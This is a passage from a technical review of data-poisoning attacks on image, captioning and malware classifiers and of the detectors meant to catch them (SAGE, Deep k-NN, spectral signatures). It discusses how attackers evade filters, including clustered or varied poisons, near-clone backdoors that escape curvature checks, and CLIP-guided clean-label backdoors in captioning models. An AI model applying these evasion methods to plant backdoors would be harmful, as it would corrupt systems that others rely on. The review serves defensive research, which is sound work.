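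### How SAGE uses checked poisons

SAGE, the detector of Han and colleagues, combines an outside feature extractor with checked examples of clean and poisoned images. A detector given only clean examples has to treat anything unusual as suspect, but a few confirmed poisons show which kind of unusual image to look for. SAGE therefore doesn't need poisoned ship images to lie among the frog images in its feature space, as long as the poisoned images resemble one another there.

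The extractor, a ResNet-18 with two extra layers, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Han and colleagues train it on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes that shares no images with CIFAR-10. Each training step draws 800 images, eight per class, and treats 200 of them as references with known labels. The network must predict the labels of the other 600 from their similarity to the references, so it learns to place images of the same class close together. Training takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

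To check a training set, the defender replaces the 200 references with 22 verified images from that set: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons from the base class. Each of the remaining images gets a score

ĝ = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ, which the extractor learned during training, determines how much the closest images dominate the score. The defender deletes every image with a score of 0.5 or more. The defender doesn't train anything on the 22 images, which would be far too few to fit a classifier.

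Take a suspect ship with the following invented similarities, and let τ be 13.

| Verified images | Similarity to the suspect | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned ships | 0.9 | 120,572 | 241,143 |
| 2 clean ships | 0.7 | 8,955 | 17,911 |
| 18 clean images of other classes | 0.2 | 13.5 | 242 |

The score is 241,143 / 259,296, or 0.93, so the defender deletes the ship. Another ship, with a similarity of 0.7 to the poisons, 0.8 to the clean ships and 0.2 to everything else, would score 0.21, so the defender would keep it. The 18 other images barely affect these two scores. They matter more when the detector checks frogs or cars, which must resemble a clean image of their own class to score low.

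The result depends heavily on τ. With τ at 3.5, the 18 unrelated images would hold about a third of the total weight, and the suspect's score would fall to 0.44, low enough for the detector to keep it. Han and colleagues give a learned τ of about 13.0 in one test of their chosen settings and 3.5 in another, so anyone who rebuilds the detector would need to know which value produced the published results.

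### What SAGE found

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons per attack, three values of ε from 8 to 22, and 20 trials for each. The ranges below span the averages for the three ε values.

| Attack | Poisons found, of 500 | Images removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 490–497 | 769–995 | 15–35% → 0% | 92.6–94.3% |
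| Bullseye Polytope | 496–500 | 832–858 | 95–100% → 0% | 93.7–94.3% |
| Gradient matching | 480–496 | 827–897 | 75–100% → 0–5% | 89.8–90.3% |

In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 poisons on average and deleted no more than 2% of the training set, although 35% to 51% of the deleted images were clean. The gradient-matching result is the most surprising, because Geiping and colleagues had found that distance barely separated these poisons from the rest of their class, yet SAGE found nearly all of them from two examples. This may be because changes crafted for the same target on the same network leave a similar texture in every poison, but this is a guess, since the paper doesn't show where the poisons lie in the extractor's feature space.

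The recall figures are better evidence than the attack success rates, especially for gradient matching. In the gradient-matching test, accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%, a large drop for deleting under 2% of the images. At ε = 8, the attack's success rate also fell from 75% to 10% with Deep k-NN, which caught only 19 of the 500 poisons. Something other than the deletions may have weakened both the attack and the model. The number of trials also matters, since an attack with a true success rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of failing in all 20 trials.

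SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and deleted 61 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, and accuracy stayed at about 62%. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if a large share of its poisons escapes deletion. That may be right, but the drop from six successes in 20 to two could easily be chance. SAGE was also less effective against clean-label backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

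### Why the clean examples should cover every class

Han and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the clean examples. When they took the same number from each class, SAGE could find most of the remaining poisons from two confirmed ones, and it deleted about 180 to 220 clean images. When they chose at random, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find a similar number and deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

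If a defender draws 20 images at random from ten equal classes, each class has a 12% chance of being left out, so an average of about 1.2 classes are missing. If cars are missing, a clean car has no verified car to match, and SAGE deletes it if it looks even slightly more like a poisoned ship than like any of the clean examples. SAGE can delete many clean cars this way.

The figure of 180 to 220 clean images doesn't match the paper's main results, in which SAGE deleted 347 to 506 for the same three attacks at ε = 8. But random selection did much worse than either result, so covering every class still seems to help.

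### Where would two confirmed poisons come from?

SAGE starts with two confirmed poisons from the attack it is meant to detect. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a random sample of 200 contains two on average, so an inspector who made no mistakes could find them in a day or two. At the miss rate in the human study, an inspector would have to check about 1,430 images to flag two poisons, and would also flag about 130 clean images with no way to tell which two were the poisons.

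Han and colleagues accept that quick visual checks aren't enough and assume that a forensic expert examines each image closely. They don't say what the expert would look for. Comparing an image with its original would reveal the changes, but a defender who had the originals could train on them instead.

Smaller attacks make the search even harder. Narcissus needs only 25 poisons on CIFAR-10, so even an inspector who recognized every poison would have to check 4,000 images to find two on average.

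A defender could instead wait for an attack to succeed and work backwards. Shan (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, reports a method that traces an attack back to its poisons with 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. The method starts from a misclassified input and repeatedly clusters and prunes the training data, according to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024). *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes another method, which looks for training examples with an unusually large influence on the model's output. The same 2024 paper found that both methods work less well on unbalanced training data.

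These methods could supply two confirmed poisons, but if one method has already found 97% of the attack's poisons, SAGE can add little. SAGE would be more useful if poisons from an old attack could help detect a new one with a different target or base class. Han and colleagues did not test this. Their confirmed poisons always came from the same attack as the ones they were looking for.

The clean examples carry a risk too. When 10% of the ships are poisoned, there is a 19% chance that two ships chosen at random include at least one poison. In the worked example, mistaking one poisoned ship for a clean one would lower the suspect's score from 0.93 to about 0.65, and the defender would still delete the suspect. If both "clean" ships were poisons, the score would fall just below 0.5 and the defender would keep the suspect. Han and colleagues did not measure the effect of such mistakes. Meta-Sift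 could perhaps choose the clean examples more safely, though nobody has reported combining the two methods.

### Attackers who know about SAGE

An attacker could try to make the poisons look less like the verified poisons, or more like the verified clean images, in SAGE's feature space. However, Han and colleagues point out that the attacker may not have the extractor's weights and can't know which 22 images the defender will verify, because the defender chooses them after the attack.

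Lacking the extractor's weights may not hinder an attacker much. CIFAR-100 is public and the extractor takes half an hour to train, so an attacker could train several similar ones and craft poisons against all of them, as Convex Polytope does with substitute networks. Not knowing the 22 images is a bigger problem, but an attacker could still aim for the region where most clean ship images lie.

The more serious threat, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, is an attacker who makes the poisons different from one another. A defender would then learn little about the other 498 poisons from two confirmed ones. The researchers expect this variation to make each poison less effective, but they didn't test it. The loss of effectiveness might be small for gradient matching, which only needs the sum of the poisons' gradients to point in the right direction. An attacker could also split the poisons between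 two methods or two base classes, and a defender who had confirmed poisons from only one of them might never find the others.

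## How far can the published detection rates be trusted?

Peri and colleagues reported that Deep k-NN, the vote among each image's nearest neighbours, caught more than 99% of clean-label poisons. In October 2026, Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for SAGE. At ε = 8 it caught an average of 34 of 500 feature-collision poisons, 64.5 of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons and 19 of 500 gradient-matching poisons. It did better when the attacker could change the pixels more:

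| ε | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 (7%) | 64.5 (13%) | 19 (4%) |
| 16 | 85 (17%) | 176 (35%) | 39 (8%) |
| 22 | 115 (23%) | 219 (44%) | 56 (11%) |

The detector deleted between 186 and 188 clean images in each of the nine tests, or about 0.4% of the clean data. The simplest explanation for this narrow range is that the detector used the same network every time, so the clean images kept their positions and only the poisons moved. Even in the worst case, the detector was ten times as likely to delete a poison as a clean image.

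The results behind these averages varied widely between trials, each of which paired a different target with a different set of base images. For Bullseye Polytope at ε = 22, the average was 219 poisons, with a standard deviation of 124.

### Which differences explain the gap?

The studies differed in several ways. Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN under conditions close to the original ones, so their result is a useful third data point.

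| Study and attack | Poisons and training images | Limit on pixel changes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues, feature collision | 50 in 50,000 | None, with a 30% watermark | 99.9% |
| Peri and colleagues, Convex Polytope | 5 in 500 | 25.5 | 100% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope, k = 10 | 5 in 500 | 25.5 | 99% |
| Han and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope | 500 in 50,000 | 22 | 44% |
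| Han and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope | 500 in 50,000 | 8 | 13% |

The poisons that the detector missed in the 2026 tests must have been too far from the frogs, at least in the network it used. The larger number of poisons can't explain the low recall, because Han and colleagues set k to 5,000, the number of images per class. A poison deep among the frogs would have at most 499 other poisons among its 5,000 neighbours, so the frogs would easily outvote them and the detector would catch it.

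Peri and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence, but that explains little of the difference in detection rates either. It could matter for feature collision, which succeeded in only three of Han and colleagues' 20 trials at ε = 8, because poisons that never get near their target both fail as an attack and pass Deep k-NN's vote. Deep k-NN caught about 680 feature-collision poisons over those 20 trials. Even if all of them came from the three successful attacks, which used 1,500 poisons, recall on those attacks would be only 45%. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all 20 trials at ε = 8, so counting only successful attacks would leave Deep k-NN's recall on it at 13%.

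The pixel limit matters much more. A 30% watermark can change a pixel by up to 76.5 before the search for a collision starts, almost ten times the limit at ε = 8. It also puts content from the target into every poison, which any reasonable network could pick up. The 799 poisons (out of 800) that Deep k-NN caught in the original feature-collision test were therefore much less subtle than the ones it missed in 2026.

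But recall fell from about 99% to 44% even though the limits, 22 and 25.5, are nearly the same. The choice of network may account for much of the rest. In the original Convex Polytope test, the attacker made each set of poisons on many substitute networks so that they would surround the target in networks the attacker had never seen. This also made them visible to a defender using one of those substitutes. Han and colleagues' Bullseye attacker knew the victim's extractor and had to surround the target only in that network. They don't name the extractor they used for Deep k-NN. If it was a different one, many of the poisons may have had features similar to those of ordinary ships.

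A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a clean linear classifier scores how much more an image looks like a frog than a ship, and the target scores 1. Bullseye Polytope tries to put the average of the poisons on the target, so the scores of 500 poisons should total 500. If the 435.5 poisons that passed the vote at ε = 8 all scored exactly zero, the 64.5 that failed would need to average 7.75, almost eight times the target's score, and even more if any of the others looked more like ships than frogs. More likely, the poisons did not surround the target in the detector's feature space. They may not have surrounded it in the victim's feature space either, since an attack can succeed without doing so.

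Even two networks of the same type may not share a collision. Aghakhani and colleagues usually trained the substitute and victim networks on the same images. When the two sets did not overlap, Bullseye Polytope and Convex Polytope both succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time. A defender who trains an independent network to keep it free of poisons may therefore lose the evidence that a label-consistency check needs.

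### When the poisons outnumber the target class

Deep k-NN failed for a different reason in tests by De Gaspari and colleagues, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 66% of the time after filtering. Their 14% poison budget put 70 poisons in a set of 500 images, with only 50 frog images to outvote them.

The paper is unclear about whether the attacker added poisons or substituted them for existing images. The threat model allows only substitution, which can't produce 70 poisons from 50 ship images. For some of their plots, the researchers used base images from outside the training set, which suggests they added the poisons. Either way, each poison has 69 others that share its label.

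Suppose the poisons form a tight group among the frogs:

| k | Neighbouring poisons | Neighbouring frogs | Other neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| 100 | 69 | 31 | 0 | Kept |
| 119 | 69 | 50 | 0 | Kept |
| 150 | 69 | 50 | 31 | Kept |

The poisons outnumber the frogs at every k because there are only 50 frogs. This would be true even if the poisons weren't tightly grouped. If the poisons and frogs were evenly mixed, a poison's 50 nearest neighbours would include about 29 poisons and 21 frogs.

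Every k in the range that Peri and colleagues recommend, here 50 to 100, is too small for a budget of 14%. Against a tight group, a k of 50 can handle a budget of about 5%, and a k of 100 can handle about 10%. With substitution alone, the attacker could make at most 50 poisons, and the frogs could win the vote 50 to 49.

Copying the images in smaller classes, as Peri and colleagues advise, might have prevented this failure. If the attacker added 70 poisons, the ship class would have 120 images, so the defender would copy frog images until the frog class also had 120. With k = 140, a poison in a tight group would have 69 neighbours labelled "ship" and 71 labelled "frog", so the defender would delete it. De Gaspari and colleagues don't mention trying this.

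Feature collision succeeded only 8% of the time against the same vote. Its poisons were more spread out in De Gaspari and colleagues' plots and formed smaller groups, some far from the frogs. A poison in a small group has fewer other poisons nearby to count in its favor, and one far from the frogs may do no harm. The plots show characteristic vectors rather than positions in the last layer, so they give only a hint of what happened in the vote.

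Deep k-NN therefore failed for different reasons in the two studies. De Gaspari and colleagues' poisons could outvote the frogs around them, which a defender can partly fix by changing k and balancing the classes. Most of the poisons in Han and colleagues' tests apparently weren't among the frogs, so they had no label mismatch with their neighbours for deep k-NN to detect, whatever the value of k.

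### How can an attack fail when most of its poisons survive?

Attacks sometimes failed even when recall was low. Deleting only 13% of the Bullseye poisons at ε = 8 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95%, so damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

The geometry of the attack might. Put the ships at 0 on a line and the target at 1, and suppose the 500 poisons have an average position of 1. Deleting 65 of them at random would leave the average about where it was. But a vote deletes the poisons that have moved farthest towards the frogs. If those 65 have an average position of 3, the remaining 435 have an average of

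(500 − 65 × 3) / 435 = 0.70

so their centre falls well short of the target. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that Bullseye Polytope needs most of its poisons when the extractor is frozen.

The gradient matching result is harder to explain. The attack's success rate at ε = 8 fell from 75% to 10%, although Deep k-NN caught only 19 of the 500 poisons. If about 40 of the 500 are effective, as Yang and colleagues estimated, a random 19 would include only one or two of them, so the vote would have to catch effective poisons much more often than chance. That could happen if the effective poisons are also the ones that move closest to the frogs.

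However, something else seems to have changed too. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7% after Deep k-NN deleted 205 of the 50,000 images. In the same test, EPIC deleted about 19,400 images, and accuracy fell to 87.9%. EPIC deleted about 19,200 more images than Deep k-NN, yet its accuracy was less than two percentage points lower, so deleting 205 images is unlikely to explain a drop of five points. Across all five defences and all three values of ε, the defended models had accuracies between 87.9% and 91.2%, however many images the defence removed.

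The Tiny ImageNet results have the same problem. Deep k-NN deleted 220 of 100,000 images and left the model with 55.8% accuracy. SAGE deleted 187 and left it with 61.7%, slightly higher than with no defence. EPIC deleted about 40,000 and left it with 55.7%, almost the same as Deep k-NN.

The most likely explanation is that some of the defended models were trained differently from the undefended ones, although the paper describes a single procedure for each setting. Differences in training can easily change accuracy this much. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips and 87.1% without them. Filtering doesn't usually lower accuracy this much. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, which used one procedure throughout, models trained from scratch after SAGE's filtering were 93% to 95% accurate.

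A change in training could weaken the attack as well as the model. Stopping early or using a different learning rate might do this. Leaving out the crops and flips probably wouldn't weaken the attack, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that crops and flips make attacks less successful. Han and colleagues could test for this effect by training a model on the full poisoned dataset with exactly the same procedure as the defended models.

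Their own results suggest that the change in training isn't the whole story. Meta-Sift caught slightly more gradient-matching poisons than Deep k-NN at every ε, and its models were about as accurate, but it left the attack much stronger:

| ε | Caught by Deep k-NN | Success after Deep k-NN | Caught by Meta-Sift | Success after Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 10% | 24 | 20% |
| 16 | 39 | 10% | 51 | 40% |
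| 22 | 56 | 5% | 59 | 60% |

Across all 60 trials, the attack succeeded 54 times with no defence, 24 times after Meta-Sift and 5 times after Deep k-NN. If both sets of defended models were trained the same way, the difference between the two defences must come from which images each deleted. The effective-poison explanation and the change in training may therefore each account for part of the results, but the published figures don't show how much.

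An attack can also fail because the defence has badly damaged the model. When De Gaspari and colleagues raised the poison budget past about 8%, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching became less successful against spectral signatures. By then, the detector was deleting more of the training set, and the classifier had become much less accurate.

### What a common benchmark shows about attack strength

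A detection rate depends partly on the strength of the attack, which can vary between experiments even when the attack is the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark to compare attacks under the same conditions. It fixes ε at 8 and uses the same randomly chosen targets and base images for every attack, with 100 trials in most tests.

For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the victim takes an extractor trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a classifier on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. When training from scratch, the victim uses all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. The Tiny ImageNet tests allow 250 poisons. The table gives attack success rates, where "known" and "unknown" refer to whether the attacker has the victim's extractor.

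| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known | Tiny ImageNet, unknown | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |
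| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The ranking of the attacks changes from column to column. Convex Polytope beats feature collision on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the extractor, but does much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Bullseye Polytope almost never works against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, yet it beats gradient matching on Tiny ImageNet. That last comparison uses only 25 trials, and the attacker knew the victim's architecture. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three architectures, two of them unknown to the attacker.

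Changing the size of the training set can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often, even when the share of poisons stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share at 1% and otherwise followed each attack's original set-up. With five poisons in 500 images, Convex Polytope succeeded every time and the label-consistent backdoor 6% of the time. With 500 poisons in 50,000 images, the rates were 26% and 92%. Testing a detector only on the smaller set would therefore measure it against Convex Polytope at its most effective and a backdoor that rarely worked.

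Other parts of the set-up matter less consistently than the paper suggests. With crops, flips and normalised data, switching from Adam to SGD, the most common optimiser, reduced Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12% but raised feature collision's from 42% to 51%. Schwarzschild and colleagues nevertheless say that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. They also say that success depends heavily on the pair of classes, but feature collision's success rate was 80% with the original pairs and 92% with random pairs, while Convex Polytope's rates were 83% and 88%, a difference well within the margin of error.

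Results on the same benchmark can also differ. The benchmark's main table gives feature collision a 22% success rate against a known extractor, while an appendix table gives 16% for what appears to be the same test. Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's settings, but their gradient-matching attack succeeded 75% of the time at ε = 8, compared with 45% in the benchmark's test on the same architecture. Their transfer-learning models were about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the benchmark's ResNet-18 models were 80% accurate. Their larger training set explains some of that difference. Their extractor may also have already learned the CIFAR-10 classes, which would change where the clean images and poisons lie in its feature space.

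The tests also differ in how realistic their poison budgets are. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and recorded the sources of the first 100 results. For each class, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. An attacker who controls one popular website might therefore be able to alter about a tenth of a class, as in Han and colleagues' tests. Supplying more poisons than the class has clean images, as in De Gaspari and colleagues' tests, would be much harder.

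### What if the attacker knows about the filter?

All these detection rates were measured against attackers who ignored the detector. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows how much difference it can make when an attacker plans for one. The attacks added up to 3% poisoned data to make linear classifiers less accurate overall, while the defender's filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class.

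They considered five filters, which judged each point by one of the following:

- its distance from the centre of its class;
- its position along the line between the two class centres;
- its loss under a model trained on all the data;
- how far it lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" reports that the filters stopped every earlier attack tested. The paper's own attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. The effect varied widely between datasets. One of the attacks raised the error on features from dog and fish pictures from 1% to 8% but hardly affected the error on handwritten ones and sevens.

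The attacker places the poisons close together, so that each one has near neighbours and looks normal to the distance-based filter. This also makes the model more likely to fit the poisons, which lowers their loss. Class centres are harder to influence with only 3% of the data, so the attacker also works out which positions the two centre-based filters allow and looks for the most damaging poisons among them.

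Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisons needn't weaken the attack. Their result applies to a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression when the filter accepts points within a fixed convex region for each class. An attacker who can produce a model with many different poisons can then produce the same model with copies of just two points, one from each class. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

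These results don't give an error rate for Deep k-NN. The nearest-neighbour filter in this study measures distance and ignores labels, so a small cluster of poisons is enough to evade it. Deep k-NN counts labels, and with a large k it also includes the frogs around the cluster. The attackers also had more freedom than a clean-label attacker, because they could choose the poisons' labels, controlled the classifier's input features directly, and knew the clean training data and the test set. The study does show that a filter's success against attacks not designed to evade it is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who has planned for it.

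There is much less evidence about label-consistency checks. Peri and colleagues say that Deep k-NN may be less effective when poisons don't cluster near the target class, but none of the studies compared here tested an attacker who planned for the nearest-neighbor vote. The closest result is Dey and Islam's test with false labels, in which the attacker evaded one detector almost completely but another caught more than half of the changed labels.

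A check can be hard to evade for an attacker who relies on surrounding the target with poisons. Suppose the defender has the same extractor as the victim and a clean linear classifier that correctly labels the target "frog". The defender deletes every training image labelled "ship" that the classifier doesn't label "ship". All the remaining poisons are on the ship side of a flat boundary, and so is every weighted average of them. The target is on the other side, so the remaining poisons can't surround it.

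By this argument, the attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but it might still work. The argument also doesn't fully apply to Deep k-NN, which has no flat boundary and will keep poisons right next to the target if there are enough of them. An attacker could exploit any difference between the defender's extractor and the victim's by penalizing poisons that resemble frogs in the defender's feature space. Gradient matching could use the same penalty, and it doesn't need to surround the target. None of these studies measured how much the penalty would weaken either attack.

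### Can a poison be provably undetectable?

A recent theorem seems to limit detection. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that some poisons can have a large effect on a model while leaving almost no trace in its input curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. A strong backdoor would normally produce a spike in curvature along the trigger direction that a defender could look for.

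The proof uses kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training examples. It serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical poisons with the false label 1, at a distance r from an input that carries the trigger. With the exponential kernel, the similarity between the two is

k₀ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

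where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The poisons change the model's output for the triggered input by

Δf = k₀m / (c + m)

where c depends on the amount of regularisation and the size of the training set. The spike in curvature is

Λ = (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)²

As r shrinks, k₀ approaches 1 and the poisons' effect approaches m/(c + m), but the spike shrinks to zero. With m = 10, c = 10 and ℓ = 1, for example:

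| Distance r | Change in output | Curvature spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |

Moving the poisons ten times closer makes them more effective and reduces the spike by a factor of 37. Below a certain size, a defender couldn't distinguish the spike from the model's ordinary curvature. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor also worked at poison rates too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature.

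The theorem covers mislabelled backdoor poisons and assumes that they form a tight cluster that dominates the model's behaviour near the trigger. Real networks only approximate kernel regression, and clean-label attacks such as gradient matching don't need a tight cluster. "Undetectable" here also means undetectable by one particular test. The theorem doesn't cover the labels of a poison's neighbours in feature space, where closeness can make a poison easier to detect. A feature-collision poison that almost coincides with its target lies among frog images but is labelled "ship", which is the mismatch Deep k-NN is designed to detect.

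## Do these methods work outside small image datasets?

Most of the detection rates above come from CIFAR-10, whose images are small. The attacks also work on much larger datasets, and gradient matching, for example, succeeded on ImageNet. None of the detection tests described so far used a training set that large. Han and colleagues' largest dataset was Tiny ImageNet, and Saha and colleagues tried spectral signatures on ImageNet photographs, but with only two classes at a time.

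### Full-size photographs and real objects as triggers

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses a trigger that someone can wear or hold in front of a camera. For example, an employee might wear a certain pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system identifies them as the chief executive. The attacker changes each pixel value in correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive by up to 16, without adding sunglasses to any of them.

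A mislabelled attack would add photographs of the employee in sunglasses with the label "chief executive". Dao and colleagues craft poisons that imitate the effect of those photographs in one of three ways:

- Parameter matching makes one training step on the poisons move the weights to where several steps on the mislabelled photographs would.
- Gradient matching aligns the poisons' gradient with that of the mislabelled photographs.
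- Feature matching moves the poisons' average position in feature space onto the average position of the employee in sunglasses. As in Bullseye Polytope, no single poison has to lie there.

The experiments tested two triggers on 12,675 photographs of 100 people and two on 14,081 photographs of 46 kinds of animal. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisons, a tenth of the base class. The table gives success rates when the victim fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained network.

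| Trigger | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Mislabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 66% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 27% | 75% | 59% | 73% |
| Phone | 2% | 62% | 32% | 56% |

Feature matching succeeded 94% of the time with the tennis ball and 88% with the phone when the feature extractor was frozen. It succeeded much less often when every layer could train, and feature collisions weaken in the same way on small images.

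Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences and summarise the results briefly. Two filters, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, removed some poisons but often flagged many clean photographs. One method that repairs the trained model worked well. An earlier version of the paper, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), gives figures for one gradient-matching attack on faces. That version used four filters that analyse the network's internal representations, including SCAN, a statistical test.

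| Filter | Poisons caught | Clean photographs lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.7% |
| Activation clustering | 62% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 73% | 20% | 99.7% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The percentages fit a total of 37 poisons, of which SPECTRE missed ten and spectral signatures missed one. Ten poisons were therefore enough for a nearly perfect attack. According to the paper, only a few poisons are effective, and these are hard to detect. But any ten might have been enough, and deleting 27 poisons at random would have shown which explanation is right. The result for spectral signatures covers only one pair of people, so it is weak evidence that the method works on faces in general.

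The 2024 version describes Deep k-NN in its appendix but leaves it out of the results. The omission matters because Deep k-NN's neighbour vote might do well here. In a clean network, some of the poisons lay close to the photographs with the trigger, and those photographs overlapped with ordinary ones of the same person.

Another experiment in that version shows how useful position in feature space can be to a defender who knows the trigger. The researchers added 23 unaltered photographs of the base-class person wearing the sunglasses, and the trigger then worked 62% of the time. When they deleted the 34 base-class photographs closest in feature space to the other person in sunglasses, the success rate fell to 6%. When they instead deleted 34 at random, it was 70%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have images of it to measure distance from.

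### What neighbour search would cost

Comparing every pair of images is feasible even for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Its 1.28 million training photographs form about 820 billion pairs, some 650 times as many as in CIFAR-10. With 2,048 activations per photograph, each comparison takes about 4,000 operations. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would need about 34 seconds, plus the time to sort the results. For a web-scale set of 400 million images, the comparisons would take about 38 days on one such processor, or less than a day on 50.

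Approximate nearest-neighbor search methods skip most pairwise comparisons, but they are usually designed to return a short list of close matches. Deep k-NN needs k to be at least the number of examples in a class, which is about 1,300 for ImageNet.

False positives may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Apart from ties, the vote deletes a clean image whenever a nearest-neighbour classifier would give it the wrong label. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. If a nearest-neighbour classifier using the extractor's features were 80% accurate on it, the defender would delete a fifth of the clean photographs, or about 256,000. Training the extractor on the suspect labels would reduce that number, but it would also let poisons move back among images of the class they are labelled as.

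### Captions instead of class labels

A neighbour vote only works if different images can share a label. Models that describe pictures or answer questions about them learn from free text, and captions of similar pictures rarely match word for word. Without classes, the defender also can't use class size to choose k, the number of neighbours that vote.

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) attack such models without changing any captions. They try to make a model write "dog" in place of "people" when a picture contains a faint trigger pattern. To poison a picture, they use an image generator guided by CLIP to redraw its most important part, so that CLIP's representation of the result is close to that of a picture with the trigger. They set no limit on pixel changes and only try to make the result look natural.

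In captioning tests on four models with 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 7% to 13% for Narcissus, Sleeper Agent and the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues. Guo and colleagues suggest that poisons made for classifiers contain too little of the detail that a captioning model uses.

They tried four defences, and none stopped the attack. All four examine the trained model or the inputs it receives later, rather than searching the training set for poisons. They don't test a check that follows from how the attack works. If CLIP places a poisoned picture of a dog near a triggered picture of a person, the poisoned picture should match its own caption less well than a clean picture would. A defender could measure that match directly, without using classes or neighbours. An attacker could respond by adding a penalty that keeps the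 picture close to its caption, but this would weaken the attack somewhat.

*HalluProbe* describes two existing methods, BYE and TCAP, that look for poisoned examples by their unusual attention patterns (how strongly the model weighs different parts of its input). Its own method checks a whole model rather than individual examples. It adds noise to ordinary pictures so that the model relies more on its language habits, then counts the words that appear only when the model is guessing. If one word, such as "dog", dominates across unrelated pictures, the method flags the model. It classified 87.5% to 97.9% of models correctly, depending on the model type and the attack, but all of those attacks changed the text. For clean-label attacks, *HalluProbe* suggests amplifying the guessing further but reports no test of this.

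### Malware: fixed trigger values in a few editable features

Many malware classifiers use decision trees to label a program benign or malicious, based on numbers that describe properties such as its size and structure. Decision trees have no hidden layers and therefore no learned feature space, so a poison detector has to work on the input numbers instead.

Attackers also have less freedom with malware than with images. They can change every pixel of an image slightly, but most changes to a program's features would break the program or have no counterpart in a real file. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, therefore allowed changes to only 17 of 2,381 features in the EMBER 2018 dataset and 19 of 2,568 in EMBER 2024. The attacker sets those features to fixed trigger values in some benign programs and keeps the label "benign".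 Malware with the same values should then pass as benign. The researchers edited only the feature values, not the programs themselves, so they haven't shown that a working program can carry these triggers.

They kept the features fixed and compared ways of choosing the values, with 1% of the data poisoned. Their main detector, Isolation Forest, splits the data at random and flags examples that are isolated after only a few splits. They ran it on 32 important features. In the experiments shown in the table, the attacker poisoned benign programs that already resembled malware. The success rates are for models trained without filtering.

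| Values the attacker chose | Success, 2018 | Recall, 2018 | Success, 2024 | Recall, 2024 |
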